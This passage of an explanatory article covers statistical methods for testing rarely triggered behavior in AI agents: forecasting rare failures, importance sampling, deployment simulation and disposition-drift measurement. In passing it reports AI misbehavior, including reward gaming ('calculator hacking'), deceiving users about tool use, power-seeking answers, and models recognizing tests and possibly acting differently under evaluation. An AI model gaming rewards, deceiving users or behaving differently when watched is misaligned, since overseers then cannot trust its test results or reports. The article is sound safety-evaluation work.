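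Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dimensions that had changed most clearly. On the new self-interest questions, the fall shrank to 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because a result that stands out among several is often partly luck. The company could likewise retest each branch that raises an alarm, using fresh situations. With a second test at the 5 percent level, only about one false alarm would survive every eight updates, on average. But a real fault would also have to show up twice. If each test has 80 percent power, the company would confirm only 64 percent of real faults, so it shouldn't treat a clean second test as proof that the first alarm was false. For a branch that protects confidential files, somebody should read the records of the failed runs whatever the second test shows.

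Testing many branches also produces some clean results by chance. If all 50 branches failed 1 percent of the time, two or three of them would probably still show no failures in 300 runs each.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has listed

Testers can't set up a trigger they haven't thought of. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to use a sample of ordinary inputs to estimate how bad the worst input would be in a much larger sample.

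They use the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that an answer to a given query shows the unwanted behavior. A thousand queries might produce no bad answer at all, but some of them will have come closer than others. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores follow a regular pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

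log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the score that only 1 query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, which gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints this step with the sign of b reversed.) Converting Q(n) back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's probability of triggering the behavior. Suppose p is 10^−6 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, p will be about 0.2 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000. A behavior that never appeared in testing could therefore appear after the model is deployed.

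Jones and colleagues tried this on queries meant to get instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They sampled between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to succeed, so they extrapolated to as many as 900 times the number sampled. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28 percent of forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, though mostly for very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

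Jones and colleagues also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts, such as one that sets a model up as a health assistant, would lead the model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Their predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what an agent does with real tools.

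Their method assumes that queries in service come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the sample is large enough to show the pattern among the worst queries. The second assumption is a problem for contingency branches. If the upload company drew 1,000 ordinary runs, there would be a 90 percent chance that none included a scanner failure. The ten highest scores would then come from runs with a working scanner, such as those with an insistent user or a confusing file, and a line fitted to them would give no information about what happens when the scanner breaks. The forecast could predict behavior that gradually worsens under pressure, but it would probably miss a trigger that puts the agent in an entirely different situation.

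Getting the probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which researchers can read from a model's outputs without sampling. In a more realistic test, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The upload company would have to sample whole agent runs in a similar way, because an agent can send out an unscanned file in many ways.

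### Estimating very small probabilities

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of estimating how likely a random input is to produce one particular output when that chance is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each combination, they picked 256 target tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model would choose with probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

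The more successful approach was importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from an altered distribution, q, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the alteration afterwards:

estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the chance of drawing input x normally, q(x) is the chance of drawing it from the altered distribution, and h(x) is 1 if the model produces the target output and 0 if it doesn't. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the altered distribution as it is normally gets a weight of 1/1,000.

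Staging a trigger is a simple case of this. The testers draw only runs in which the scanner fails, which makes those runs 10,000 times as common as in service, so they multiply the failure rate they measure by 1/10,000. Nobody knows in advance which inputs matter for a single output token, so Wu and Hilton used the model's internal calculations to find words that made that token more likely. Changing the odds of each word separately worked better on the smaller models, while searching for combinations of words worked better on the larger ones.

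Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton's second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need one. It records the list of numbers inside the model just before the model chooses its output, and splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. If the parts are also independent, any first part could occur with any second part, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target:

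estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which a_i + b_j produces the target) / n²

With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, perhaps because the two parts aren't truly independent.

Neither approach is ready to use on agents. The experiments covered one output token at a time, chosen without randomness, on inputs whose words were drawn independently of each other. Wu and Hilton say the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

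Later work has come somewhat closer. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They alter the model's internal state to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models without a reasoning phase. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to produce the rare event. They choose these answers using the model's internal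 data, so customers of hosted models can't use this method either.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a black box and includes results for two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For those two, it measured only how often answers run far too long, which a program can check by counting. Deciding whether an agent handled a broken scanner correctly takes more judgment, and each attempt takes longer. When the company can name a trigger, staging it is still simpler than any of these methods.

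### Whether a forecast carries over to the next version

Jones and colleagues, like Wu and Hilton, forecast from small samples to larger ones on the same model, so their results don't show whether a forecast still holds after a model is updated. The best evidence on that comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI. They took conversations users had with one GPT-5 model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

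For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than simply assuming that rates hadn't changed since the previous model for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly changed, so old measurements were often a decent guide. But 11 of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation did better on 8 of those. A company can't tell beforehand whether its branch's rate will change much, so it has to test the new version.

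The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming training rewards that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools behaved. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Reusing old conversations therefore distorted the results much less than using unrealistic tools.

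Random conversations would rarely trigger a contingency branch. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehavior that occur in at least 0.003 percent of traffic. At the upload company, the branch runs in 0.01 percent of traffic, so a fault in it would reach 0.003 percent only if the branch failed in about 30 percent of its runs.

Unlike the forecast, the test situations can be reused at every update. The company could record the start of 300 real uploads, replay each one up to the scan, and make the scanner fail there. The situations would be varied, with ordinary users' wording and realistic files. Because the old version would have taken the first steps in each recording, the new version might have to continue work it would have done differently. A few complete runs would show whether this matters.

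### Checking the test itself

Before relying on the results, the company should find out how much they vary when nothing has changed and how small a fault they can reveal. Kaplan's instrument measures both for what he calls disposition drift, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as accepting human oversight or refusing dangerous requests. He tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. He wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, and had a third model reword them so that each had six versions. He also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate language model classified each reply as acceptable or unacceptable.

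Kaplan first compared each model with itself by having it answer every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two runs, so any difference had to be noise. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 percent level. Most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness and only 2 to 16 percent from the model that sorted their answers, so asking more questions would reduce the noise more than using a better sorting model.

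To make changes of known size, he then trained copies of each model on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. If the test works, a larger share should produce a larger measured change. He also calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error (a measure of how much the result varies by chance). For Qwen with its reasoning phase on, this was about 3 points on the self-interest questions. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was between about 6.5 and 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

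With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75 percent harmful answers had a self-interest score within 3 points of that of a copy trained only on correct answers. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than the copy's. A short phase of reasoning had hidden most of the training's effect. A company that tests the upload branch with reasoning on can't rely on those results if it later turns reasoning down to save money.

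The upload company could check its own test in a similar way, by first running the old version twice on the same staged failures to see how much the results differ. It would then break the branch on purpose, for example by deleting "tell its owner" from the prompt in 5 percent of the runs, and see whether the test detects the change. A test of 30 runs would usually include only one or two altered prompts, and about 21 percent of such tests would include none. Testers should also run the two versions in the same period, because Kaplan found differences of up to 3 points when the same model ran on different servers.

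Kaplan didn't test any provider's updates, so his results don't show how much drift a real update causes. He used two small models in a chat format, with only one training run for most doses. Measuring the noise and then inducing a known change should still work for a larger model and a different task, but the figures of 3 to 11 points won't apply.

### Staged failures that differ from real ones

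These calculations describe how the branch behaves in staged runs. If real scanner failures look different, even 3,000 clean runs may be weak evidence of how the branch will handle them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, compared simulated conversations with real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0 percent of the real conversations but in only 22.4 percent of the simulated ones. Even so, people who tried to tell them apart mistook 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real ones. A test can therefore seem realistic to a reviewer and still differ from real use in ways that could matter. For example, a real file owner might write "just send it" where a staged one writes a polite paragraph about the delay.

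Models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and agent work came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 76 to 89 percent of the time. Within each commercial product family, the newest model was best at this. That could make comparisons between versions unfair, since a new version may recognize a staged failure that the old one mistook for a real one.

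Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured only whether models could recognize a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models' ability to detect a test and their tendency to behave differently in one can diverge considerably. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no more or less drift than the others. The concern has still affected formal assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned because the model so frequently said it was being tested.

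An agent that suspects a test might follow the branch more carefully than usual, making the staged failure rate too low. It might also decide that nothing it does has consequences and upload the file, making the rate too high. Telling the agent to ignore the possibility of a test would draw attention to that possibility and change the prompt the company is trying to test.

It is better to remove the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues found that models were about as likely to suspect a test in their simulated conversations as in real use, and much less likely than in traditional evaluations. Replaying recorded uploads should have a similar benefit, as long as the stand-in scanner returns the same error messages as the real one, after the same delays. File names such as "test1" and an upload service that accepts everything instantly could reveal the test.

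The company can also compare its staged results with the few real scanner failures it sees. If 300 staged runs lead it to expect a mistake rate of 1 percent or less, the chance of two or more mistakes in a year's 36 scanner failures should be at most about 5 percent. Two mistakes would therefore be a good reason to doubt the staged results, and the testers could use the records of those two failures to decide what to stage next.
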